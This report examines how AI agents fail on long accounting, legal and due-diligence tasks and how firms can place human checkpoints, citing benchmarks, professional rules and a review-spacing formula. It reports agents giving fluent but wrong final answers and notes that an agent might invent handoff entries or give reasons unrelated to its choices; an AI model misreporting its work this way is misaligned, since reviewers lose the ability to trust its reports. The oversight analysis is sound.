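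In one of their worked examples, a law firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded it as an expense, when it should have recorded an asset recoverable from the client. Muse Spark 1.1 retrieved the bills, found that the asset account and the supporting ledger both had a balance of zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. But the balance was zero because the costs had gone to the wrong account. The agent never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover them, so Benchek and colleagues classify the main failure as incomplete information gathering. Its final answer listed several matching balances, which could easily have reassured a reader.

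*OfficePrism* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simpler task. An agent had to check when three employees' contracts expired and file an alert naming only those that expired before a certain date. It found all three dates, filed the alert and wrote a fluent, confident answer, but it failed the task because of a reasoning error that the wording didn't show.

A better harness did little to improve the accounting agents' scores. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a harness modelled on the one that Ramp, a finance software company, uses for its own agents. It blocked repeated tool calls, validated commands and let the agent delegate work. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points, or 0.3 without Grok 4.5, the only model with a statistically significant gain. These results are not evidence against keeping notes, because none of the harness's listed features required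 the agent to record its assumptions or carry its findings forward.

### Conclusions passed on without their basis

When an agent delegates work, it creates a handoff inside the run. In the Ramp harness, the main agent can start a subagent, which runs its own loop on a narrower question and returns the result. The main agent saves space in its context window by not reading the files itself, but it also can't see what the subagent overlooked.

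Claude Fable 5 used subagents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, and scored 0.8 points lower than it did in the ordinary harness. GLM-5.2 delegated almost as often and scored half a point higher. Benchek and colleagues conclude that how much a model delegates reflects its habits more than any benefit to its score. They did not measure how often a subagent's result arrived without its source, so the harm from this kind of break is an inference.

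A handoff note that states a conclusion without its basis can hide a mistake. In one failure, a charity held $15,000 that it could release only with a donor's authorisation. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as the donor's written authorisation and released the money. If it had passed the work on with the note "donor has authorised release", the next agent or a partner would have had no reason to doubt it. "Release authorised: programme director's report" is hardly longer, and anyone who knows that the donor must approve would see the mistake.

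### Documents that change during editing

Agents also pass work on through the documents they edit. If an agent alters a figure while reorganising a schedule, the next agent will treat the altered figure as the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up over a series of edits.

To measure damage to documents without asking experts to write correct answers, Laban and colleagues used edits that a second instruction can reverse. In an accounting task, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger matches the original. A program written for each type of document compares the contents and ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

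Researchers tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents from 52 fields of work. Each test had 20 edits, in 10 pairs. Every edit took place in a new session, so the model received the current document with no memory of earlier versions.

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
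| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

The three models lost about 25% of the content on average. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.4% per edit, but about 80% of the damage came from severe failures, which Laban and colleagues define as pairs of edits that lower the score by at least 10 points. A reviewer who checks two or three edits and finds them perfect may have missed a severe failure among the others.

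Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted it, leaving entries in place but wrong. Counting the rows in a ledger would catch a deletion but not a changed amount.

Damage increased with document length. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Its main score was 71.5%. Removing irrelevant files from its context raised the score to 77.8%, while giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered it to 68.3%, partly because the tools added more text to read. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes.

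These figures don't predict how a firm's own documents would fare, because the test requires extensive restructuring with nobody checking the result, and newer models would probably do better. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same researchers at Microsoft Research, calls it a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. It also reports that the models lost less than 1% on average when editing Python code. The result still supports the simple precaution of keeping the original extracts read-only and having the agent work on a copy. When an agent needs a client's figure at step 15, it should take it from the extract made at step 3, not from a table it has since rearranged four times.

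### Whether agents benefit from notes

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on notes. In it, an agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns eight employees and pays their salaries. About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the original amount, and the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures.

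The harness in a study by He and colleagues deletes everything older than 20 turns. An agent can carry text past that point only in a scratchpad, a file of its own notes that the harness adds to the prompt at every turn. An agent that doesn't write down which clients to avoid is likely to accept their contracts again. The researchers ran 12 models three times each and call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success.

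| Model | Notes written per 100 turns | Average final funds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1,270,000 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1,210,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 |

The study does not show that notes cause success. It never tested models without the scratchpad or made them use it more, and a better model may both write more notes and make better decisions. Writing notes is also not enough to prevent mistakes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted a correct formula for whether its staff could meet a deadline, along with the rule "one task at a time", but on the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. Later, its notes still gave a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once accepted a contract from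 a client on its own blacklist.

Keeping more of the history did not reliably replace the notes. He et al. increased the history window from 20 turns to 30, 40 and 50 for four models. Three did best at 30 turns and got worse beyond that, while GPT-5.4 did best at 20.

### Five working practices

None of these studies compared agents with and without the following five practices, so all five are recommendations. Some have better indirect support than others.

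| Practice | Nearest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the brief in a file and reread it at set points | Compaction drops rules that exist only in the conversation | Indirect |
| Keep a plan file | Scratchpad use in *YC-Bench* | Correlation |
| Keep a register of assumptions and open questions | Client blacklists in *YC-Bench* | Correlation |
| Store facts only with their source | Misattributed authority in *APEX-Accounting* | Individual cases |
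| Require a handoff note with set fields | Missing basis in the same cases | Reasoning only |

The brief file should contain the task and the rules, including any that a partner adds during the run. The harness should insert it into the agent's context after every compaction and before each new phase, which in the due-diligence case means steps 3, 8, 13 and 17. The agent shouldn't decide when to reread the file, because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look for it. Nor should it be able to edit the file, since repeated editing can degrade documents. Rereading keeps the rules in context but doesn't ensure that the agent follows them, so *Lost in Context Compaction* is right to test retention and compliance separately.

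A plan file lists the steps, which of them are complete and what the agent has decided so far. The agent should record the reason beside each decision, because otherwise a new plan can preserve an old mistake, as happened in the failed runs described in the previous section. It should also update the plan at the end of each phase and delete outdated figures, or it will have the same problem Claude Sonnet 4.6 had with its bank balance.

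An assumption belongs in the **register** if the sources don't settle it and a later figure depends on it. Each entry should give the assumption, the reason for it, the evidence that would disprove it, the steps that depend on it and the person who can settle it. In YC-Bench, the three best models wrote explicit rules against clients that had caused failures, and they accepted those clients' contracts at a quarter of the next-best model's rate. A due-diligence register should likewise turn one observation into a rule for later steps. It should stay short, because a list of 200 assumptions is another long document that the agent may ignore.

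The agent should store every figure with the file and page it came from, and mark it as copied, calculated or judged. Those marks would have helped at step 4. The accounts contain the amount of 1.2 million but not the word "recurring", which was the agent's own judgment. The agent put both in one table without distinguishing them, which gave its opinion the same standing as a client record.

A handoff note with required fields makes omissions visible, because a missing item leaves a blank. In a free-form summary, the writer can omit whatever seems unimportant, which is how compaction loses caveats. Filling in the fields takes time, so it makes sense to require a note at the end of a phase or when work passes to a new agent or person, but not after every step.

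A firm can test these practices on its own work by taking an old project, planting a one-off gain in the accounts and running the agent with and without the register. A handful of runs would prove little, because agents vary so much between attempts. By a standard calculation, the firm would need about 80 runs of each version to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%. Using several old projects would be better than using one, since a practice that helps an agent catch a building sale may not help it catch a disputed invoice.

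### A handoff note for step 7

If its notes had no set fields, the due-diligence agent might end the extraction phase with this one: "Extraction complete. Recurring profit is 7.2 million and agrees with the accounts." The total does agree with the accounts, and the next agent would start on the adjustments with no sign of a problem.

Suppose instead that the firm requires an entry for every item of income above 0.1 million, since an error of that size would change the price by 0.8 million. The entry for the building gain would look like this:

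| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Handoff | From extraction (steps 3–7) to earnings adjustments (steps 8–12) |
| Rule from the brief | Include only profit that will recur each year |
| Amount | 1.2 million, included in total profit of 7.2 million |
| Source | Annual accounts, income statement and note 9 |
| What produced the income | Sale of a building |
| Same item in the two previous years | None |
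| Label | Recurring |
| Basis for the label | Agent's judgement at step 4. No supporting document |
| Evidence against the label | Cash flow statement lists the money from the sale as an investment item |
| Work that depends on it | Adjusted earnings, valuation, explanation of profit growth |
| Effect on the price if the label is wrong | 1.2 million × 8 = 9.6 million too high |
| Open question | Will the company earn this income again? |
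| Who decides, and by when | The accountant, before step 8 |

The note can expose the mistake even if the agent never suspects one. To complete it, the agent has to look up what produced the income and whether the company earned it in earlier years. The answers, "Sale of a building" and "None", then appear a few lines from "Recurring", and an accountant would see the conflict in seconds. The agent might leave the evidence field blank because it didn't connect the cash flow statement with the gain, but the other fields would still be enough to show the conflict.

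The agent could also invent an entry, or give a reason that had little to do with how it chose the label, so the accountant should open note 9 and the cash flow statement herself. The harness also has to hold step 8 until she answers the open question, because another agent might read the note and carry on anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with its own rules. Once she changes the label to "one-off", the agent can start the adjustments with recurring profit of 6 million.

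## Reviews and records that professional rules require

In the due-diligence case, the firm chose to have an accountant answer the open question before step 8. Professional rules impose other checkpoints, which a firm can't omit however good its agents are. Most of these rules require a review before the work leaves the firm and let the firm decide what to check earlier.

Auditors have the most detailed rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of listed companies and securities brokers. Its *AS 1201* covers supervision, *AS 1215* covers documentation, and *AS 1220* covers a second review by someone who did not lead the audit. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, has issued *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms.

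Lawyers have broader duties. In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. In England and Wales, solicitors follow the codes of conduct of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

| Rules | Who reviews | When | Records | Covers agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1201 and AS 1215 | The partner leading the audit, with help from senior staff | Before the firm releases its report | Who did the work, who reviewed it and when; seven years | Not mentioned |
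| AS 1220 | A second partner, or someone equally qualified | Before the client may use the report | The reviewer, the documents reviewed and the approval date; seven years | Not mentioned |
| FRC guidance | Staff competent to spot the tool's likely errors | At chosen points during a run, and at the end | In its examples, the use of the tool and its effect on the audit; no period of its own | Yes |
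| ABA Opinion 512 | The lawyer responsible for the work | Before relying on the output or filing it in court | No AI log or retention period | Generative AI in general |
| SRA codes | The supervising solicitor | No fixed stage | Enough to demonstrate compliance; no period for AI records | Not mentioned |

A due-diligence report for a private buyer is not an audit, so the first three rows do not apply to the 20-step case. The firm would still owe its client competent work, but no PCAOB standard would require a second partner to approve the report.

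### Supervision and second review in US audits

Under AS 1201, the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, must supervise everyone working on it. Senior staff can do much of the checking, but this doesn't reduce the partner's responsibility. The partner must personally read enough of the file to determine that the team carried out its plan, made appropriate significant judgements and has evidence for its conclusions.

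The focus on significant judgements makes sense when people do the work, because they usually know when they are making one. Suppose an audit team uses an agent to test a company's profit forecast, and the agent labels a gain on a building "recurring", as at step 4. Unless the agent marks the label as its own judgement, nobody will list it as one. The partner could then review every judgement on the list and still miss this important one.

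AS 1220 also requires an engagement quality review. The reviewer must know enough to have led the audit and must be independent of the company. Except at some small firms, nobody who led either of the two previous audits can be the reviewer. The reviewer also can't make decisions for the audit team, since that would mean reviewing their own work.

The reviewer talks to the partner and the team, reads documents and evaluates the significant judgements. A reviewer who knows of a significant deficiency, such as missing evidence or a wrong overall conclusion, can't approve the report. This review is a checkpoint because the firm can't let the client use the report without the reviewer's approval.

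This review comes late, however, and the reviewer does not redo the audit. If the building sale is missing from the file, the reviewer has little chance of finding it. Compulsory reviews can also be done poorly. According to *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (O'Bannon, 2023), 42% of the firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 received a quality-control criticism about these reviews.

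### What an audit file must show

Under AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the audit file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who performed the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both.

The standard has no rule for naming an agent. A cautious firm would name the person who ran the agent, the agent and its version, and the person who reviewed the result, so that the record shows both who answers for the work and how the team produced it.

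Evidence that contradicts the conclusion is harder to deal with. The auditor must keep any information they have "identified" on a significant issue if it conflicts with their final view. A junior who notices that the cash flow statement contradicts the forecast has clearly identified a conflict. An agent might read the same statement and never mention the conflict, or mention it once in its working and carry on. It is then debatable whether the auditor has identified it. Keeping any passage that mentions the conflict is safer, but someone must first find it in the agent's working.

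If an inspector finds that the record of a procedure is missing, the firm needs other persuasive evidence that the team carried it out. An oral explanation alone, such as a partner's recollection that the agent did the check, isn't enough. Asking the agent for an explanation months later wouldn't help much either, because its answer would be new text rather than a record of the original run.

The firm must complete all necessary procedures and reviews before releasing the report, then assemble the final file within 14 days. The previous limit was 45 days, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Once the file is complete, the firm can't remove documents, and any it adds must have a date, a name and a reason. A firm whose agent software automatically deletes old runs has to copy what it needs before the file is complete.

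The seven-year retention period for audit files starts on the date the firm releases the report. Records of the firm's quality-control system, which would probably include its general tests of an agent, follow a different standard, QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. In September, the PCAOB adopted amendments shortening the retention period for these records from seven years to five, and Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. A firm that applied the new period to its audit files would destroy them two years too early.

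### Control points in the UK guidance

The UK guidance addresses agents directly. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance leaves most decisions to the firm's professional judgement.

The FRC distinguishes review of an agent's final output from oversight during the run. Oversight happens at "control points", where a person might check an intermediate result, authorise an action or choose what the agent does next. A firm can set control points to occur when a particular result is ready, when the agent is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity. A control point is a checkpoint, as this report uses the term, if the agent has to wait for the person's decision.

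The FRC calls the spread of small errors through a system "amplification risk" and notes that an early review reduces the number of steps a firm must repeat. It also suggests that the system record its goal, current state and main intermediate results, much like the plan file described earlier. The FRC treats the person at the control point as another possible source of error, since an auditor who doesn't understand the task or trusts the system too readily can approve a bad result.

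How much a person has to check depends partly on how well the firm has tested the tool. The FRC illustrates this with two hypothetical tools.

The first tool summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor assess risk. The auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm in the example considered a more complex tool that might need less review, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

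The second tool helps the auditor choose which contracts to test. A model extracts terms that may signal a risk of misstated revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates the ones that need judgement. Software then combines the results into a score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. The auditor also checks whether the overall result fits what they know about the company and answers any questions the tool refers to them, but nobody reviews the classifications one by one.

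The second approach is efficient, but a risky contract with a low score might never reach a person. The firm therefore depends heavily on its tests before deployment. In the example, these cover different industries and contract wording, as well as deliberately ambiguous cases. The FRC also suggests testing a tool again when an update materially changes its performance. Neither example involves an agent that plans its own work. The contract tool follows a workflow that people designed in full, so the example is weak support for supervising a more independent agent equally lightly.

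The examples also show what belongs on the audit file. The team using the contract tool records that it did so, why the tool was suitable, which contracts the tool selected, which risk indicators those contracts had and what testing followed. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. UK audit regulations separately require firms to keep their working papers for at least six years.

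The FRC's guidance is nearly 60 pages long. *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends starting with these examples.

### What lawyers have to check

ABA opinions are advisory. Each US state sets its own binding rules for lawyers, usually based on the ABA's model rules. Opinion 512 applies several of the model rules to generative AI. Of the subjects it covers, competence and supervision are the most relevant to checkpoints.

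Competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and to verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read all the remaining contracts. But a lawyer can't leave work that calls for professional judgement entirely to the tool. Before filing anything with a court, the lawyer needs to check it, including every citation.

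Under the supervision rules, lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on the use of AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The opinion also draws on Model Rule 5.3, which covers help from people who are not lawyers. In 2012, the ABA changed that rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

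Opinion 512 predates the widespread use of agents in legal work. Its advice suits a lawyer who asks for a draft and then reads it. But an agent can search a client's files, decide which contracts matter and draft a memo before the lawyer sees anything. Checking the memo's citations would not reveal a contract that the agent had wrongly left out.

The SRA's codes hold solicitors accountable for work done under their supervision and require them to supervise it effectively. Firms must have an effective system for supervising client matters and keep records that demonstrate compliance. The codes were not written for agents, but the SRA has applied its existing rules to a firm built around AI. In May 2025, it authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA said that the system would need the client's approval before taking a step and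 would not propose case law, and that named solicitors would remain accountable for its work.

### Approval points in Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers agents in any industry. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and it concentrates on three situations:

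- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data or making a final decision in a legal matter
- actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records, making payments or sending messages
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task

The framework also advises organisations to make approval requests easy to understand, train the people who answer them and check periodically that their oversight still works.

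This is more specific than most professional rules, but it works better for some kinds of error than others. In the due-diligence case, it would clearly require approval at step 20, when the agent sends the report to the buyer. It would probably not require approval at step 4, because the agent only writes a label in its own table, which is ordinary and easy to reverse. A firm that placed checkpoints only at dangerous actions would catch an unauthorised payment but could miss the misclassified gain until the end.

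### The EU AI Act and most professional work

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design them for human oversight, so that people can understand a system's limits, resist trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

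These articles require that someone be able to step in, but not that a person approve every output. The EU's six-month minimum is shorter than the seven years required for US audit files, so a firm subject to both couldn't apply the EU period to all its records.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not cover most legal and accounting work, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping a judge research and apply the law, but not drafting a contract for a client, closing a company's books or preparing a due-diligence report.

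A firm may still have one agent in the high-risk class and another outside it. A consultancy's agent for ranking a client's job applicants would normally be in the class, while its agent for market research would not. Professional duties still apply to whoever signs work outside the class.

### Whether an agent can be supervised like a junior

Large audit firms describe their use of AI in terms that fit existing rules. PwC calls its approach "human-led" and "tech-powered". EY's published principles for responsible AI include accountability, meaning clear ownership of AI systems and their outputs. These are the firms' own general statements, not evidence of how well their reviews work. A client would learn more by asking at which steps a person can stop the agent and how often someone has done so.

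The case for keeping the existing rules is that they already adjust supervision to the worker and make responsibility clear. Under AS 1201, the amount of supervision depends on the task, the risk of misstatement and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. A firm can likewise test an agent, find the tasks it does poorly and supervise those more closely, as a partner would with a new graduate. A partner who signs a wrong opinion can't blame the junior or the software. Separate rules for agents could weaken that responsibility by suggesting that some of it lies elsewhere.

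These rules also rely on juniors to speak up. AS 1201 makes each team member responsible for raising significant concerns, and under AS 1215 anyone who disagrees with a final conclusion should document the disagreement. Juniors often express doubt informally too. A junior who doesn't know whether a gain will recur may ask a colleague, write a question mark in the margin or sound uncertain when the partner asks about it. The FRC warns that AI tools tend to sound fluent and confident even when they are wrong, so the partner doesn't get these signs of doubt.

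A partner who has worked with a junior for a year has some idea of when to trust them, even though juniors can also be confidently wrong and some hide their mistakes. This is harder to learn about an agent, which can handle the same task differently from one run to the next and may change suddenly when the firm installs a new model.

Firms can instruct an agent to request human judgement when its confidence is low, as in the FRC's contract example, where the deliberately ambiguous contracts test whether it does so. This is a good control for uncertainty that the model detects, but it doesn't catch mistakes made when the model detects none. Such mistakes were common in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

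The existing rules are therefore adequate for deciding who is responsible, but they give little guidance on when that person should check the work. A partner supervising a junior can wait for the junior to raise some of the questions. With an agent, she has to decide in advance which entries someone will check against the source, including entries the agent hasn't flagged as doubtful.

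## Deciding where to place human checkpoints

The partner in the due-diligence case has to choose her checkpoints before the run starts. Reviewing each of the 20 steps could take longer than doing the work by hand. A single review at the end is quick, but by then the building gain is already in the earnings, the valuation and the text. To decide where to place reviews between these extremes, she needs to know which steps depend on each other, which actions nobody can undo, how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of those mistakes a reviewer would catch. Whatever the answers, she has to keep any review that professional rules require.

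### Mapping the steps

The first task is to list the steps and note which earlier results each one uses. For the due-diligence report, the list looks like this:

| Steps | Main input | Later steps that could inherit an error | Can the firm undo the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: brief and plan | Client's instructions | 18 | Yes |
| 3–7: extraction | Company's records | 13 | Yes |
| 8–12: adjustments | Extracted figures and labels | 8 | Yes |
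| 13–16: valuation | Adjusted earnings | 4 | Yes |
| 17–19: drafting | All earlier results | 1 | Yes |
| 20: sending | Finished report | 0 | No |

Next, the firm marks the irreversible actions. Sending the report is an obvious one, but others look harmless. If the agent emails the target company's finance director to ask about the building gain, the firm can't take the question back, and she now knows that the gain worries the buyer.

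Because agents write their own plans, extraction may end at step 7 in one run and step 11 in the next. A checkpoint tied to an event, such as "extraction complete" or "about to send an email", is safer than one tied to a step number. The harness can then stop the run whenever the event occurs.

### What a pilot can prove

The firm also needs to know the agent's error rate on the firm's own work. Published benchmarks can't provide it, because they use different files, a different harness and often an older model. The firm can measure it in a pilot, in which the agent repeats projects the firm has already finished. An accountant checks every step against the client's records and notes where each root error occurs.

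A pilot can find no errors even if the agent sometimes makes them. Suppose the accountant finds none in 60 runs. If a share q of all runs contained an error, the chance of 60 clean runs would be (1 − q)^60. This chance is 5% when q is 4.9%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that errors occur in no more than about 5% of runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the firm would need about 300 clean runs.

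This limit covers only errors the accountant would notice. If she notices 60% of all errors, the limit for all errors rises to about 8%. The pilot must also resemble future work, so one run on each of 60 projects is much better than 60 runs on the same project. Errors cluster within runs, so counting steps instead of runs would give a misleading limit of 0.25% (3 divided by 1,200 steps).

Most pilots will find some errors. If 6 of the 60 runs have a root error in the five extraction steps, the estimated error rate is 10% of runs, or about 2% per step. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 4% to 21% of runs, or 0.8% to 4.5% per step.

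The reviewer's detection rate needs a separate test. The firm can plant 20 errors in old projects and give the projects to an accountant who doesn't know where the errors are. If she finds 12, her estimated detection rate is 60%, with an interval of 36% to 81%.

The firm should then test its review policy on new cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the firm sets a reliability target, uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that meets it, and then tests that policy, unchanged, on a separate set. Without the second set, a firm that compares 20 policies on the same runs may pick one that met the target by chance.

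Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical-audit cases, with a policy that determined which finished audits went to a clinician. In one type of case, the agent had to decide from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The amount of review an agent needs therefore depends on whether the policy can pick out its wrong answers, as well as on its accuracy. A target of 76% would be too low for most client work, since it allows almost one wrong result in four.

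The firm can compare policies for reviewing finished work fairly easily by applying each one to the same stored runs. A checkpoint in the middle of a run is harder to test. If the accountant corrects a label at step 7, everything after it may change, so the firm has to rerun the rest or simulate it.

### Five places for a checkpoint

| Place | What the reviewer checks | What the review can miss |
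|---|---|---|
| Brief | Whether the task and its limits match the client's request | Everything the agent does later |
| Plan | Whether the steps would answer the brief, and from which sources | A good plan carried out badly |
| Extracted evidence | Whether the figures and labels match the client's records | Documents the agent never opened, and later judgements |
| Irreversible action | Whether this action should happen, with this content and recipient | Errors already built into the content |
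| Delivery | Whether the whole deliverable is consistent and supports its conclusion | Errors that all the figures share |

The brief and the plan are the quickest to review because each may fit on a page, and a mistake in either can ruin the whole run. Evidence takes longer because the reviewer has to open the client's files, but this is the last stage at which the building sale and its label are easy to compare.

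A review before an irreversible action is worthwhile even when errors are rare, because the firm can't repair the damage. Professional rules often require a review at delivery. A reviewer at that stage can readily catch contradictions and missing sections but will struggle to find an early error that later steps built on.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides some evidence on where checks could help. In the study's 95 failed runs, 13 root faults began when an agent received or set up the task, 24 during planning, 34 while the agent was carrying out a step, 10 when it interpreted a result, and only one at the final handoff. The planning category also covers revising a plan and choosing the next action, so a review of the first plan might not have caught all 24.

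Ten of the 13 faults at the start occurred because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The partner should therefore check the brief as the working agent received it, because rereading her own instructions would not reveal this problem.

### Which controls might have reached the errors

In the same study, the annotating model identified the kinds of control that could have detected and stopped each fault. It could list several controls for one run, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. It also chose the most direct control for each run.

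| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
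| Rules that block certain actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests with a known right answer | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures come from a model's judgements about written records. The researchers did not rerun the agents with any of the controls in place, so nobody knows how many failures each control would have prevented.

The 33% for human review does not measure how well people review, because no people took part in the runs. A person who compares the agent's table with the cash flow statement is also doing much of what the study credits to an independent judge. The study's table is more useful as a guide to what a reviewer should read. A reviewer who sees only the agent's conclusions lacks the evidence that makes the judge look so effective.

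The task contract's score is a good reason to spend time on the brief. The contract records the required outcome, the limits, the evidence and the agent's authority before work begins, so the agent can't loosen the criteria when its plan changes.

### How many steps to leave between reviews

On a long run, the firm also has to decide how much work the agent may do between reviews. Frequent reviews take up staff time, while infrequent ones leave more work to redo after an error. A simple model balances the two costs:

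- k is the number of steps between reviews.
- c is the time that one review takes.
- p is the chance of a new root error at each step.
- r is the time needed to redo one affected step.
- d is the chance that a review catches an error that is present.

Reviews cost c/k per step. An error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two reviews, so about k/2 steps pass before the next one. If that review misses it, the agent completes another k steps before the next chance to catch it. On average, reviewers miss an error (1 − d)/d times before they catch it. The expected number of affected steps is therefore:

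k/2 + k(1 − d)/d = k(2 − d)/(2d)

Multiplying this by p and r gives the expected cost of rework per step. The total cost per step is:

c/k + p·r·k(2 − d)/(2d)

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

k* = √(2cd / (p·r·(2 − d)))

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes, the error rate is 2% per step and each affected step takes 10 minutes to redo. If reviews catch every error, the best spacing is about 14 steps. If they catch 60%, it is about 9. All of these inputs are assumptions, and changing them can change the answer a great deal:

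| Review time | Error rate per step | Errors caught per review | Best spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2% | 100% | 14 steps |
| 20 minutes | 2% | 60% | 9 steps |
| 20 minutes | 0.8% | 60% | 15 steps |
| 20 minutes | 4.5% | 60% | 6 steps |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 60% | 5 steps |

The rates of 0.8% and 4.5% are the two ends of the interval from the 60-run pilot, so even a fairly large pilot narrows the best spacing only to between 6 and 15 steps. The spacing doesn't need to be precise, though, because halving or doubling the best spacing raises the total cost in this model by only 25%.

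*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That limit is close to the spacing for a 60% detection rate, but it doesn't confirm the model, since the firms may have chosen their limits for other reasons.

The formula has the same form as J. W. Young's 1974 rule for how often to save a computer's state. His best interval between saves is the square root of twice the product of the time needed to save and the average time between failures. Unlike the formula here, Young's rule has no detection rate, because a crash is obvious.

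*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for language models. Its agent redoes every step since the last accepted check, including those before the error, so its formula has no factor of 2. With the figures above and perfect detection, the best spacing would be about 10 steps instead of 14.

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 4.9% per step. They correctly predicted that checking every four steps would be the most efficient way to keep failures below 10%. Only one of 100 chains failed with these checks, compared with 49 of 100 in a separate set without checks. This is good evidence for the mathematics under favourable conditions, because the checker was a program that never made a mistake. An accountant deciding whether a profit will recur is much less reliable.

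### Where the spacing rule goes wrong

The formula uses a constant error rate, but many agents make their decisive mistakes early. If the error rate is 4% in the early steps and 1% later, and each checkpoint catches 60% of errors, it is best to place a checkpoint about every 7 steps at first and every 13 afterwards. Even in the arithmetic test, the error rate varied sharply within a chain.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing checks when steps can differ in their error rates and in the time needed to check and fix them. The method works backwards from the end of the task. For each starting point, it compares the expected time for every possible next check, including the time to confirm the work, find the first error and redo what follows. In a five-step example with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and the same checking and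 fixing times for every step, the method places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5 once a person has verified step 1.

They then compared these checks with a single check at the end in a study of 48 people. The intermediate checks reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and the researchers simulated the agent and chose its errors. Their model also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, and that everything before a verified step is correct. Both assumptions often fail in professional work. For example, an accountant can approve the figures at step 7 and still have missed the building gain.

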